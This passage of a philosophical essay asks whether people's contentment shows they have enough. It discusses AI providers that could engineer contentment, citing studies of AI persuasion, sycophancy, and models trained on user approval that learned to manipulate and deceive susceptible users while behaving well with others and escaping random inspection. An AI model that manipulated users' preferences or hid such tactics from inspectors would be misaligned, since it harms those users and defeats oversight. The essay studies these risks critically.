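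The most serious problem with requiring the listed goods is that some people live well without all of them, such as the people Davies describes who cannot plan their lives. Many of their carers report that they live well, and a theory that denied this could harm them when doctors ration treatment or decide whether keeping someone alive is in that person's interests.

Davies adds that people can meet a standard defined as the absence of pressure and still not have enough. A highly dependent person may face no significant pressure against succeeding but live badly because nobody gives them enough support. Removing obstacles helps people who can then act for themselves. Axelsen and Nielsen will find this problem difficult to avoid because they judge everyone's situation by what would impede a normal human being, rather than the person in question.

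### Letting contentment settle one kind of claim

Davies keeps both contentment and objective standards, but a person's contentment ends or weakens only those claims to more that rest on how their life feels to them. The nurse who is content without a garden has no claim to one, because the only reason to give her a garden was that she might mind not having it. Mara still has a claim to a doctor even though she is content, because that claim rests partly on the danger to her health.

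Davies requires both autonomy and a tolerable life only for people who can plan their lives. For others, autonomy is not part of having enough, and how their life feels to them matters more. This addresses the problem that universal lists don't fit the lives of some disabled people. But it also gives power to whoever decides which people can plan, and Davies acknowledges the argument that stereotypes and bias often distort such decisions.

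Davies also limits the claims that discontent can create. A man may be miserable because of his love life, or because he is a racist and can't bear political equality, but neither gives him a claim on the state. Davies is willing to accept Huseby's view that contentment produced by manipulation doesn't count, so his position can include a condition on how contentment arose.

Davies rejects the objection that policy should stick to what can be measured from outside because nobody can see another person's mental states. He answers that we have no direct access to people's autonomy either. We infer it from what they say and do, and can judge how their lives feel to them in a similar way. Someone who gives up activities they love because of pain, or puts up with heavy side effects to relieve it, shows us something about how bad it is. Davies concedes that such evidence is very imperfect, but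 thinks it would be a mistake to treat difficulty measuring something as proof that it doesn't matter.

Davies's division works well when a claim clearly rests either on how something feels or on something else. It is harder to apply to friendship, which people value partly for how it feels and partly for other reasons. Still, the division explains why contentment can seem decisive about a garden and almost irrelevant to an infection. Neither an origin condition nor a floor explains that difference by itself.

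### A contented man who cannot leave

Tomas lives in a town that a provider runs, and he is content. He has a dry flat, a good doctor, plenty of food and a place in the choir. He cannot leave, and he cannot refuse the work or medical treatment the provider assigns him. He moved there at forty, after visiting other towns and reading the terms, and the provider has never tried to influence what he wants.

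His sister Vera lives in another town. She can leave whenever she likes and refuse anything the provider offers. She has good opportunities in every central area of life. She used to want a large garden, until the provider secretly talked her out of it. She can still think critically about other things, and she too is content.

| Test | Tomas | Vera |
|---|---|---|
| Attitude-only | enough | enough |
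| Contentment with an origin condition | enough | her contentment doesn't count |
| Freedom from duress | not enough | enough |
| Davies's pluralism | no claim based on how his life feels, but a claim to more freedom | her contentment doesn't count, but she has the freedoms she needs |

Tomas passes the checks that Sumner, Christman and Colburn suggest, because he knew what he was choosing and nobody hid anything from him. He is still under duress by Axelsen and Nielsen's standard, which holds that a person with only one viable way of life lacks sufficient freedom even if he succeeds at it. Nielsen also counts domination as a deficiency, alongside hunger and illness. If the town offered many ways of life, the locked gate alone might not put Tomas under duress, but his inability to refuse work or treatment probably still would.

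Someone who relies on an origin condition could say that Tomas used his freedom when he moved there. Axelsen and Nielsen agree that people may decline to use their opportunities. But someone who declines to see a doctor today can go tomorrow, whereas Tomas no longer has the opportunities he gave up.

Huseby might also argue that Tomas isn't content for good reason, because nobody who is unable to leave has good reason to be content. He would then agree with Axelsen and Nielsen, but only by holding that everyone has reason to want the ability to leave, which makes part of an objective floor a condition of "good reason".

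Vera's case is awkward for Axelsen and Nielsen. They would class a large garden, like hot-air ballooning, as something nobody can demand as a matter of justice, so on their view she had no claim to one before the provider intervened and has none now. Yet the provider has done something to her that she could reasonably resent. They could say that the provider wronged her but still left her with enough. This is plausible for a garden, but it would be less plausible if the provider had talked her out of everything she cared about beyond the central areas, one want at a time, while leaving each of her opportunities open.

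Even a defender of contentment has a reason to care about the gate, because Tomas may not be content next year. The defender can say that Tomas would then have a claim to leave, and that until then he lacks nothing. But if Tomas wants to leave because the provider has started treating him badly, he will have to ask that same provider to open the gate.

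## How a persuasive provider could produce contentment, and what that does to the test

Tomas's provider left his wants alone, whereas Vera's secretly talked her out of wanting a garden. Her contentment is engineered, and it differs from ordinary adjustment partly because her provider gained from it by keeping the land. When the fox decides that the grapes are sour, the only benefit is his own relief.

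Elster doubted that rulers could produce resignation on purpose, and he was probably right about the rulers of antiquity. They addressed everyone at once and judged the results by whether people rioted. A provider that talks with each person every day could answer complaints in many different ways, count how many people complain again, and keep the answers that work, without understanding why they work. It could also influence the standards people use to judge their own contentment, which ordinary adjustment changes only by accident.

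Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, explain how a system could learn to persuade people into contentment even if nobody wanted it to. In their example, Alice asks an AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later requests for fast food. The assistant was rewarded in training for her future satisfaction, and it learned that soothing her worries about her health works better than encouraging good habits. So it soothes her, and she keeps eating fast food and ends up truly satisfied, though the Alice who first asked for help would be horrified.

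In another of their examples, Bob would rather never see conspiracy theories, but if he became a believer he would want to see them all the time. The first one is worth −100 by his present standards, and each later one is worth +100 by the standards of the believer he turns into, so three in a row total +100. A system that tries to maximize the sum of Bob's satisfaction at each moment therefore does best by converting him. A provider scored on how content people are can similarly raise its score by changing either what people have or how they judge it.

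### Where a provider could intervene

Suppose again that Ana has 80 units and would be content with 100. The provider could limit what she knows about the alternatives, as it would if it never told Dora about the town. Gârbacea (2026) points out in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* that people who are satisfied with a standard AI model may not realise how much better a personalised one could serve them, because they have nothing to compare it with. Similarly, Ana may not know what she is missing if she has never met anyone with 100 units.

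The provider could also influence whom Ana compares herself with. She will probably feel differently about her 80 units if the people she hears about have 60 than if they have 130. In Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World* (1932), recorded voices teach sleeping children of the Beta caste that the Alphas above them have to work harder and that the Gammas below them are stupid, so that they will be glad to be Betas. A provider could influence Ana less crudely by choosing whose news reaches her.

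The provider could also make her content by lowering her expectations. If it announces that everyone will drop to 70 units and then leaves her with 80, she may be relieved to have the same amount she was complaining about a month earlier.

The provider might instead work on her mood, through jokes, music or an attentive companion. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) describes an experiment on 689,003 Facebook users in which changing what they saw in their feeds, without any argument, very slightly shifted the emotions they expressed. A good mood isn't contentment in Frankfurt's sense, but a cheerful Ana may be less inclined to press for more and will probably sound content to anyone who asks. An improved mood isn't always suspicious, since people can also feel better after losing a service. *Constructive Alignment* reports a randomised study in which people who gave up Facebook before the 2018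 US election reported higher well-being.

Finally, the provider could change what Ana thinks of her own attitudes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) lists a familiar tactic of making someone doubt her own judgement so that she relies on the manipulator's advice. A provider could do this gently, by reminding Ana how often her past wishes disappointed her. Gârbacea calls it "preference laundering" when a system's objectives become part of people's own preferences through long interaction. If this happened to Ana, she would sincerely defend her modest wants as her own.

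### What persuasion saves

Suppose a town has 1,000 people who each want 10 units and have 4. If a unit costs the provider $1, supplying the missing 6,000 units costs $6,000. If persuading one person to be content with 4 units costs $0.50, persuading everyone costs $500. The town passes an attitude-only test either way, so persuasion saves the provider $5,500 without affecting the result.

More generally, persuasion is the cheaper option whenever

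*k* < *s* × *p*,

where *k* is the cost of persuading one person, *s* is the number of units they are short and *p* is the price of a unit. Here *k* is 0.5 and *s* × *p* is 6. Abundance would weaken the incentive. If units cost only 0.05 each, supplying everyone would cost 300 and persuading them would still cost 500, so a provider that wanted to save resources would supply them. But people need food and heating every year, whereas persuasion might last, and the comparison would then favour persuasion again.

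The test also gives the provider no reason to stop at 4 units. If it could persuade people to be content with 2 for the same price, it could take back 2,000 units and the town would still pass. Persuasion would presumably get harder as people became hungry. All these prices are invented, and how easily AI systems can change people's attitudes is an empirical question.

As Perrier notes, this kind of influence doesn't work through prices or allocations, so an economist looking at the persuaded town would see the same people holding the same 4,000 units as before.

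### When influence is manipulation

An incentive to persuade people isn't the same as manipulating them. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) identifies four features that definitions of manipulation draw on: incentive, intent, covertness and harm. A system has an incentive to influence people if doing so increases its reward in training. It has intent if we can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour will affect some objective, even if it doesn't have a mind like ours. Its influence is covert to the degree that people are unaware of how it is trying to change them.

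| Case | Incentive | Intent | Covertness | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dora never hears of the town because few travellers pass | no | no | no | possibly |
| A provider trained on satisfaction scores has drifted into soothing Ana | yes | unclear | yes | depends on the alternative |
| A provider plans to keep Dora from hearing of the town | yes | yes | yes | depends on the alternative |
| A provider tells Ana that it wants her to want less, and why | yes | yes | no | depends on the alternative |
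| A therapist helps a patient who asked to worry less | a fee | yes | little | usually none |

A system can have an incentive and fail to act on it, perhaps because its training ended before it discovered that soothing people is rewarded. Carroll, Chan and colleagues use intent to separate systematic influence from accidents, but they acknowledge that there is no agreed way to measure intent. Strictly speaking, Ana's contentment is engineered only if the provider produced it deliberately, so a provider that came to soothe her without intending to is a borderline case. The distinction matters for deciding whom to blame but makes little difference to the test, because Ana is content with 80 units in either case and her holdings haven't changed.

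Covertness seems more important. Carroll, Chan and colleagues argue that an influence people know about is persuasion if they meaningfully assent to it and coercion if they don't. This fits Colburn's suspicion of influences that depend on concealment. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that nagging, peer pressure and guilt trips are commonly regarded as manipulation and are hard not to notice. Klenk's *(Online) Manipulation* likewise holds that manipulation is sometimes overt. If a provider told Ana every morning that children were going cold because of her demands, she would know what it was doing and might give in anyway. Concealment is therefore a good warning sign, but its absence doesn't show that the provider isn't manipulating people.

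Whether Ana was harmed depends on what would otherwise have happened. Carroll, Chan and colleagues discuss a definition on which an action harms someone if she would have been better off on balance without it. If the provider would have supplied the missing 20 units, persuading her deprived her of them. If it would have left her at 80 whatever she felt, persuading her spared her some frustration, and she may be better off. Because the provider decides which of these is true, it could defend almost any persuasion by truthfully saying that it had never intended to give her more.

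Engineered contentment could also escape rules designed for other kinds of manipulation. In *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023) examined amendments the European Parliament adopted in June 2023, before the Act was final. The amendments prohibited systems that distort people's behaviour. Franklin and colleagues wanted to add preferences, because a changed preference may not affect behaviour until much later. In Ana's case, the main effect on her behaviour is that she doesn't make a request she otherwise would have made.

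### What happens to the evidence

Contentment stops being evidence of having enough once persuasion makes it as common among people who don't have enough as among those who do. Suppose half of a population has enough and that, without persuasion, 90 per cent of this half and 20 per cent of the other half are content. The probability that a contented person has enough is then 0.82. If the provider's persuasion makes 95 per cent of each group content, that probability falls to 0.50.

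The test would get worse if the provider tried to persuade only the people it had failed to supply, which it might do because the others need less persuading. If 95 per cent of the undersupplied were content and the rate among those with enough stayed at 90 per cent, the probability that a content person had enough would fall to 0.49. Someone's contentment would then be very slight evidence that they had too little.

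Even a suspicion of persuasion makes contentment considerably weaker evidence that people have enough. If there is a one in ten chance that the provider has persuaded everyone, so that 95 per cent are content both among those who have enough and among those who don't, the probability that a contented person has enough drops from 0.82 to 0.77. If the chance is even, it drops to 0.62. A provider that had never tried to influence anyone would therefore have its own reason to want people to be able to check this, because their contentment would then be stronger evidence.

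In this example, very widespread contentment is a warning sign. Without persuasion, even people who have enough are content only 90 per cent of the time, so if 95 per cent of a town is content, supply alone probably doesn't explain it. But a careful provider could avoid this warning sign by persuading people only until 90 per cent of the town is content.

### The experience machine and soma

The arithmetic doesn't count against the view that having enough *consists in* being content. It depends on dividing people into those who have enough and those who don't before asking who is content. On this view nobody can do that, because the contented people are the ones who have enough, so if persuasion makes more people content, more people have enough, just as they would if the provider had supplied them.

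At the prices in the illustration, a provider with 6,000 to spend could bring 1,000 people up to the threshold by supplying them, or 12,000 by persuading them. If justice requires that as many people as possible have enough, the view has the strange implication that the provider would act wrongly by supplying anyone while others were still discontented.

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give people any experiences they wanted while they floated in a tank with electrodes attached to their brains. They would believe that everything was really happening. Nozick used the example to argue that more matters to us than how our lives feel from the inside. He thought we would have good reason not to plug in for life, because we want to do certain things, not just to have the experience of doing them. The example is also a problem for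 the contentment test, because a woman in the tank might have no active interest in getting more, whatever her actual circumstances.

A defender can reply that she is content with something she doesn't have. If she believes she owns a house by the sea, she is content with that house, and we don't know how she would feel about the tank. This is a good answer, and it also covers a provider that lies about what it supplies, because contentment with one's holdings has to be contentment with what one actually has. Defenders can add that our reluctance to plug in may be partly an attachment to the life we are used to. When the philosopher Felipe De Brigard asked people in 2010 to imagine learning that they had been in such a machine all along, many said they would stay.

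Huxley's novel is a harder case because its citizens know roughly what they have. Conditioning that begins before birth fits them to their work, and a drug called soma relieves any remaining unhappiness, so they have enough by the attitude-only test. Mustapha Mond, one of the rulers, defends this society by saying that people get what they want and never want what they can't get.

A defender of the test can accept this result and deny that it is a problem. On this view, the rulers have terribly wronged Huxley's citizens by stunting and drugging them, but the wrong isn't that the citizens have too little, and more money would do nothing for them. This answer is quite persuasive if holdings are only money. It is less persuasive if holdings include powers and options, because the citizens cannot form families and have no say in how their rulers condition children. The defender would have to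 say that they have enough of those powers and options too.

The answer also affects how useful the test is. People who depend on a provider presumably want to know whether they have enough partly so they can tell whether it is treating them acceptably. If the citizens of *Brave New World* pass the test, passing shouldn't reassure anyone much, and those citizens need some other principle to protect them. Defenders of the reasonable reading can avoid this problem, because drugging people into not minding something doesn't remove the reasons for minding it.

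### A provider that tells only the truth

Suppose the provider uses no drugs and tells Ana only what is true and relevant. It tells her about the Swedish lottery players, for whom an extra $100,000 made a barely detectable difference to life satisfaction. It reminds her that she hardly used the last 20 units she had, and introduces her to happy people who live on 60. She thinks it over for a month and stops wanting more.

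There is a strong case for taking Ana's contentment at face value. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) defines rational persuasion as influence through relevant facts, sound reasons and trustworthy evidence, which succeeds only if the evidence withstands the person's own scrutiny. Ana's month of thought looks like scrutiny. *Interpersonal Manipulation* describes the most influential account of manipulation as one that treats it as a kind of trickery, in which the manipulator tries to give people a belief, desire or feeling that the manipulator itself regards as mistaken. Nobody has tricked Ana in this sense. Someone might also stop wanting a bigger salary after reading Frankfurt's article, and it would be odd to discount their contentment because a philosopher had argued them into it.

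But carefully chosen true statements can mislead people. Carroll, Chan and colleagues give the example of a person who tries to stop someone from boarding a plane by telling them about real recent crashes. Suppose forty true considerations bear on whether Ana should want 100 units, twenty on each side, and the provider mentions only the twenty against. She might reason flawlessly from those twenty and still reach a conclusion that the full forty wouldn't support.

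The provider could reply that it can't tell Ana everything, so it has to choose what to tell her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers a similar defence of nudges, which are subtle influences on how people choose. On a crowded train, Jones can't avoid bumping into people, but that doesn't entitle him to bump a rival for a job out of the door just before it closes. Likewise, the provider can't avoid influencing Ana, but it could tell her about considerations on both sides. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* also counts persuasion as rational only if the persuader's goals are transparent. By that standard, the provider would have to tell Ana that it saves 20 units if she agrees.

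Suppose the provider gives Ana all forty considerations and admits its interest, but argues honestly only because it has learned from its records that honesty works best on people like her. Klenk (2024), in *Rethinking Manipulation*, would still be suspicious. He holds that people manipulate others when they choose a means of influence for its effect rather than to reveal reasons to them. He discusses a case from the philosopher Moti Gorin, in which a politician gives voters rational arguments only because she thinks this is the most likely way to win.

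Klenk's view gives Ana a reason to distrust the provider, because it will be honest only as long as honesty is useful. It is less clear that the view gives her a reason to reject what she now believes. If she has heard both sides and the arguments are sound, the provider's motive for presenting them doesn't make them less sound. Similarly, the politician's voters may have good reason to vote for her. So a provider can be manipulative in Klenk's sense and still produce reasonable contentment, and anyone judging Ana's contentment needs to look at the arguments as well as the provider's motives.

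Good arguments don't work equally well on everyone. It may be easy to persuade Ana that she can do without 20 units she hardly used, but it ought to be much harder to persuade Mara that she can do without a doctor. If truthful persuasion raised contentment to 95 per cent among people who have enough and only to 25 per cent among those who don't, the probability that a contented person has enough would be 0.79, nearly as high as without any persuasion, so contentment would still be useful evidence. But a sufficiently skilled provider might find true things to tell Mara too, such as that many chest infections clear up by themselves and that brave people have put up with worse. If, without lying, it persuaded people like Mara as often as people like Ana, we could learn nothing about people's holdings from their contentment.

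The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that researchers disagree about how to separate harmful manipulation from legitimate influence in practice. Ana's case suggests why. Even if two providers told her the same thing, we couldn't judge whether either had manipulated her without knowing what it had left out and whether it would have said the same to Mara.

### Therapy and contemplative training

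People often ask others to help change what they want or feel. A patient may want to stop craving alcohol, and a monk may spend years learning to want less. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) argues that because people often consent to such changes, it would be a mistake to prevent recommender systems from changing anyone's preferences. The systems should instead learn people's meta-preferences, meaning their preferences about what to prefer. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, distinguish permissible preference change from manipulation.

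This distinction is hard to draw from the pattern of approval and disapproval alone. Carroll, Foote and colleagues note that the mathematics of Bob's example also fits stories in which the influence seems desirable. Someone might dread a treatment beforehand and be glad of it ever after. They consider a strict standard, on which a system may influence a person only if the person, in every state of mind they could reach, would judge the result at least as good as if the system had done nothing. Therapy could meet this standard for a patient who asked for it and is glad of it. The influence on Ana fails if her earlier self would object, but so does the pressure on the drinker who is now grateful to the friends who wore him down. In Bob's case, the only policy that meets the standard is to leave him alone.

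Consent seems more promising. The 2023 amendments to the EU AI Act exempted systems with approved therapeutic purposes from the ban on subliminal techniques if people gave specific informed consent. Franklin, Tomei and Gorman accept the reasoning behind this but worry that companies could escape the ban by writing a therapeutic purpose into their terms of service. They think an informed decision requires people to understand accurate information about their alternatives, to be free of manipulation, and to know how far the system is influencing them. Ana might meet most of these conditions. She might be tired of wanting 100 units and ask the provider to help her be content with 80, and it might explain exactly how it would do that.

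Ana's request still differs from an ordinary patient's. A therapist who treats a widow's grief can't bring her husband back, but the provider could end Ana's frustration by giving her 20 units. She is choosing between frustration and treatment because the provider has withheld those units. Mara's landlord would be doing something similar if he offered to pay for a meditation course so that she would stop minding the damp. Even if the meditation were excellent and her consent fully informed, he could have repaired the wall instead.

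Contemplative teachers don't usually control what their pupils learn to live without, as when a teacher who doesn't own the hot water shows Clare how to do without hot baths. When a teacher gains from what a pupil gives up, people tend to become suspicious, as they have of religious orders that persuade rich novices to hand over their property. The suspicion is sometimes unfair, since the novice may have good reasons for her vow and the order may spend the money well, but it is reasonable to ask whether anyone would have encouraged her to take the vow if she'd had no property to give.

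Sometimes a provider will have nothing more to give. If there are only 80 units for each person, helping Ana to live with that may be the kindest thing it can do, and she may have good reason to accept. She would then be coping well with a shortage. Anyone who called 80 units enough would have to explain why she would have no claim to another 20 if the next harvest were better.

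## Evidence that AI systems can change what people believe, feel and accept

Persuading people saves a provider resources only if the persuasion works and lasts long enough to justify the effort. Since 2025, researchers have run large experiments on how conversations with AI systems affect what people believe, whether they give money away, how they feel about themselves and their friends, and which systems they approve of and return to. None of these experiments measured whether an AI system can make people lastingly content with a smaller share, though some come much closer than others.

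### Opinions about policy

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with several kinds of human persuader. Paid volunteers rated their agreement with a UK policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The researchers didn't tell them whether they were talking to a person or a machine. A control group chatted with an AI system about a non-political topic. Across three experiments with 4,055 volunteers, the AI persuaders moved people about 13 points further than the control conversation did. The table shows how far the human persuaders moved them.

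| Human persuaders | Points beyond control | AI's lead in points |
|---|---|---|
| 132 members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The AI beat the debaters even though they included four world champions, chose the proposals, were paid for their preparation time and could win cash prizes of up to £1,000. Afterwards, 43 of them came back and practised against the same AI, and they still finished about four points behind.

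The AI systems seem to have won mainly by saying more. They replied almost instantly with an average of 294 words, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, the number of checkable claims in a conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and the AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The number of checkable claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones did, and people could hardly tell when a persuader had told them something false.

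*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports an earlier set of experiments on what makes chatbots persuasive. The researchers paired 76,977 UK adults with chatbots that argued for a position on one of 707 political issues. Chatbots told to concentrate on facts and evidence were 27 per cent more persuasive than those simply told to persuade. Tailoring arguments to the individual helped by less than half a point on average. This is mildly reassuring about a provider that knows everyone well, but these chatbots knew only a few facts about each person and had not been talking to them for years.

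Chatbots became less accurate as they became more persuasive. One version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 62 per cent of the time when told to use facts, compared with 78 per cent when given other instructions. The researchers estimated that chatbots using the most persuasive combination of methods would shift people's views by 15.9 points, and that about 30 per cent of their claims would be inaccurate. But telling a chatbot to make things up did not make it more persuasive, so the errors look more like a by-product of making many claims than the reason people changed their minds.

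If errors don't explain why people are persuaded, a rule against lying might barely reduce the influence of the provider that tells Ana only the truth. Her month of thought might protect her better than that rule would, because the people in these experiments had only minutes to consider dozens of claims.

An opinion about policy is very different from contentment. Someone who comes to think that the country should spend less on housing may still want a bigger flat, and she loses nothing by changing her mind about the spending.

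### How quickly the opinions drift back

In the 2025 experiments, 36 to 42 per cent of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained a month later. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants in the later experiments again in September 2026, usually about ten months after their conversations, and 2,782 answered. The effect of the AI persuaders had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and that of the human persuaders from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero.

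Most of the shift in opinion seems to wear off early and a small part seems to persist, though the evidence comes from two experiments with different AI models. In one, the shift shrank by 60 per cent in a month. At that rate almost none would remain after ten months, but in the other experiment about a seventh did.

A provider saves less by persuading people if the persuasion wears off. In the invented town, supplying a person's missing units cost $6 and persuading them cost $0.50. If people need those units every year and persuasion wears off every month, a year of persuasion also costs $6, so the provider would have no financial reason to prefer it.

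That calculation assumes that each conversation starts from nothing. Repeated conversations might instead sustain or add to one another's effects, which Hackenburg and colleagues say future work should test. This gap matters because a provider that already talks to people every day could repeat its arguments at almost no cost.

### Giving money away

In a fourth experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues tested whether AI systems could change what people do with their money. Each of 2,888 people had a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. Before deciding, each person chatted with Claude Opus 4.6, with one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years, or, in the control group, with an AI system about something else. Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and Claude raised it by 21.3 pence.

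These people willingly ended up with less than they would otherwise have had, which brings the experiment closer to the provider's case than a change of opinion would. But people can give to charity without thinking that they have enough. A nurse may give £20 to a famine appeal and ask for a pay rise the same afternoon. The donors also had a reason to give that was unrelated to their own needs, since somebody else needed the money more. A provider that kept Ana's 20 units for itself would need a different argument, or would have to invent a needy recipient.

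About four and a half months later, the researchers gave people another £1 and the same choice, and no longer detected any effect on behaviour from either the AI or the canvassers.

### Feeling right, and feeling that one has talked enough

AI systems often flatter their users or agree with them too readily, which researchers call sycophancy. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49 per cent more often than humans did. They also ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In one, 800 people discussed a quarrel from their own lives with a flattering or a less flattering chatbot. On a seven-point scale, those who talked to the flattering one rated themselves about one point more in the right and were about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise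 repair things.

In an earlier version of the paper under the same title, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) also reported that people rated the flattering replies 9 per cent higher in quality, trusted the chatbot more and were keener to use it again. These results measure approval and intended use after a single conversation, so they show at most how dependence might begin.

Flattery might not help a provider that wants people to ask for less. If Ana complains that 80 units are too few, a sycophantic system would presumably agree. To make her content, a provider would have to contradict her, or wait until she was half inclined to settle and then praise her for it. A system that learned only to agree with people could make them feel more entitled, as participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments felt about their quarrels.

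Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, come closer to measuring a sense of having enough. In one experiment, 592 people discussed a personal problem with either a flattering or a neutral chatbot, then thought about discussing it with a friend, partner or relative. Those who had used the flattering chatbot were more likely to feel that they had already talked about the problem enough, a difference of 0.26 standard deviations. Both chatbots had the same instructions about tone and format, so the difference came mostly from how far the chatbot took the user's side.

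This resembles contentment in Frankfurt's sense, since people had less interest in getting more of something. But it concerned one conversation about one problem, and the flattering chatbot may have given people more of the sympathy they wanted from a friend rather than persuading them to want less of it.

The same researchers then followed 1,364 people for three weeks. Some had no AI system to talk to. The rest discussed personal matters every other day with a chatbot that flattered them, stayed neutral or challenged them. At the end, people with the flattering chatbot were less satisfied with their real social lives than people with the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), though they spent no less time with others. If one person were picked at random from each of these two groups, the one with the flattering chatbot would be the less satisfied about 56 per cent of the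 time.

Here an AI system seems to have made people less satisfied with something they had, while the thing itself stayed roughly the same. A provider would want the opposite effect. Satisfaction probably fell partly because people with the flattering chatbot felt almost as well understood by it as by the humans they knew, which statistically accounted for about 41 per cent of the drop. The chatbot may have given them a higher standard to judge their friends by. If so, a provider might raise people's satisfaction by lowering the standard, as it would if it told Ana mostly about people with 60 units. Ibrahim and colleagues did not test that, and social satisfaction was an exploratory measure, so the finding needs repeating before anyone relies much on it.

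People felt better after talking to the flattering chatbot than after talking to the others, but this benefit did not grow over the three weeks. Their sense that the chatbot understood them did grow, even though it kept no memory of earlier conversations.

There is less evidence about longer use. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed people who kept using social chatbots. The estimated direct link between how intensively they used one at the start and their later well-being was close to zero (−0.02, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.13 to 0.09). The paper's title attributes lower well-being to less contact with humans, an indirect effect that is compatible with a direct link near zero. Because these people chose how much to use the chatbot, the figures are weaker evidence about causes than a randomised trial would provide. They give no sign that companionship from a chatbot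 makes people steadily happier with their lives.

### What users approve of

Experiments can't show how often AI systems distort people's judgement in ordinary use. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of this in 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Some of the researchers work at Anthropic, which makes Claude. They used AI classifiers to flag conversations that might give users false beliefs, replace their moral judgement, or lead them to hand over decisions that depend on their values. Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a serious risk of false beliefs, occurred in 0.076 per cent of conversations. Milder cases were much more frequent in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, about 8 per cent of which showed at least a moderate risk of some kind.

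In a separate collection of more than 500,000 conversations that users had marked with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, those with at least a moderate risk had more approval than average. But approval was well below average when there were signs that users had acted or judged against their own values, often because they already regretted it. It was above average when users had apparently come to believe something false. So users tended to disapprove once they noticed that something had gone wrong, but people who have accepted a false belief usually don't notice.

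A provider that judged itself by approval would therefore miss some of its worst effects. But the ratings don't establish that the troubling replies caused the approval, because the raters were volunteers and nobody knows how they would have rated a different reply.

The study also measures disempowerment rather than whether people have enough. Sharma and colleagues count someone as disempowered in a situation to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements aren't authentically theirs, or their actions don't fit their values. They stress that even a prisoner could do well by this standard. The standard is close to an origin condition, and Tomas, who knew exactly what he was choosing, would probably meet it even behind a locked gate.

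### What training on approval can teach

Carroll, Foote and colleagues' example of an assistant that learned to soothe Alice instead of helping her eat well was theoretical. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) observed something similar in an experiment, described in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained language models to win the approval of simulated users, and the models learned to manipulate and deceive those users. Even when only 2 per cent of the users were susceptible, the models could learn to identify and manipulate them while behaving well with everyone else.

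The users were language models, so the result shows what this kind of training can produce, not how real people would respond. But it suggests that checking on a provider could be difficult. In a town of 1,000 people, that 2 per cent would be 20 residents, and an inspector who read the conversations of 30 residents chosen at random would have a better than even chance of missing all 20.

For later experiments, in 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues used real people's responses in more than 56,000 conversations to train a model to predict which replies would change someone's mind. A chatbot then drafted at least a dozen replies at each turn and sent the one predicted to be most persuasive. This raised the persuasiveness of two freely available models by about 2.3 points, and made the smaller of them, which can run on a laptop, roughly as persuasive as a much larger commercial model. The average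 gain for commercial models was only about 0.6 points. A provider could use the same method to choose its replies to complaints.

Training doesn't always go wrong in this way. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model, a system that scores replies during training, which Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. They used 360 artificial prompts designed to invite bad advice. When they chose the highest-scoring of up to 32 replies, the share of disempowering replies barely changed. Users apparently liked such replies, whereas the model didn't favour them, but it didn't reliably mark them down either.

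These studies rewarded AI systems for winning approval, changing opinions or behaving well in general. A provider trained on how content people say they are would learn from a different signal, and might develop tactics that don't appear in any of these studies.

### Reasons to doubt that a provider could do it

A sceptic can say that these experiments overstate how persuasive AI systems are. The volunteers had agreed to take part, received about £12 an hour, and gave the conversation their attention. Outside a paid study, many would have left. They also had little to lose by being persuaded, because they were either changing an opinion or giving away part of a pound they had just received.

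Real shortages are different because people keep feeling them. Someone persuaded about tax policy may not think about tax again for months, but someone in a cold flat feels the cold every night. Clark, d'Ambrosio and Ghislandi found that people in Germany who became poor stayed less satisfied for as long as they were poor, despite having good reason to make the best of it. It would be surprising if a fourteen-minute chat could reconcile people to poverty when years of living with it did not. Hackenburg and colleagues also found that AI's lead over human persuaders was somewhat smaller among people who knew more about the issue, and most people know more about their own lives than about public policy.

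People may also resist once they know what a persuader wants. So far researchers have mostly tested the narrower question of whether people respond differently when they know that a machine is speaking. Cheng and colleagues told some people that a flattering reply came from an AI system and others that it came from a human, and found no significant difference in its effect on how right they felt or how willing they were to make amends. But people who know that an AI wrote something may still not know that it will save 20 units if they agree. People asked for a donation presumably do know what the persuader wants, and they still gave more when Claude asked than when the canvassers did, though they may have thought the purpose a good one.

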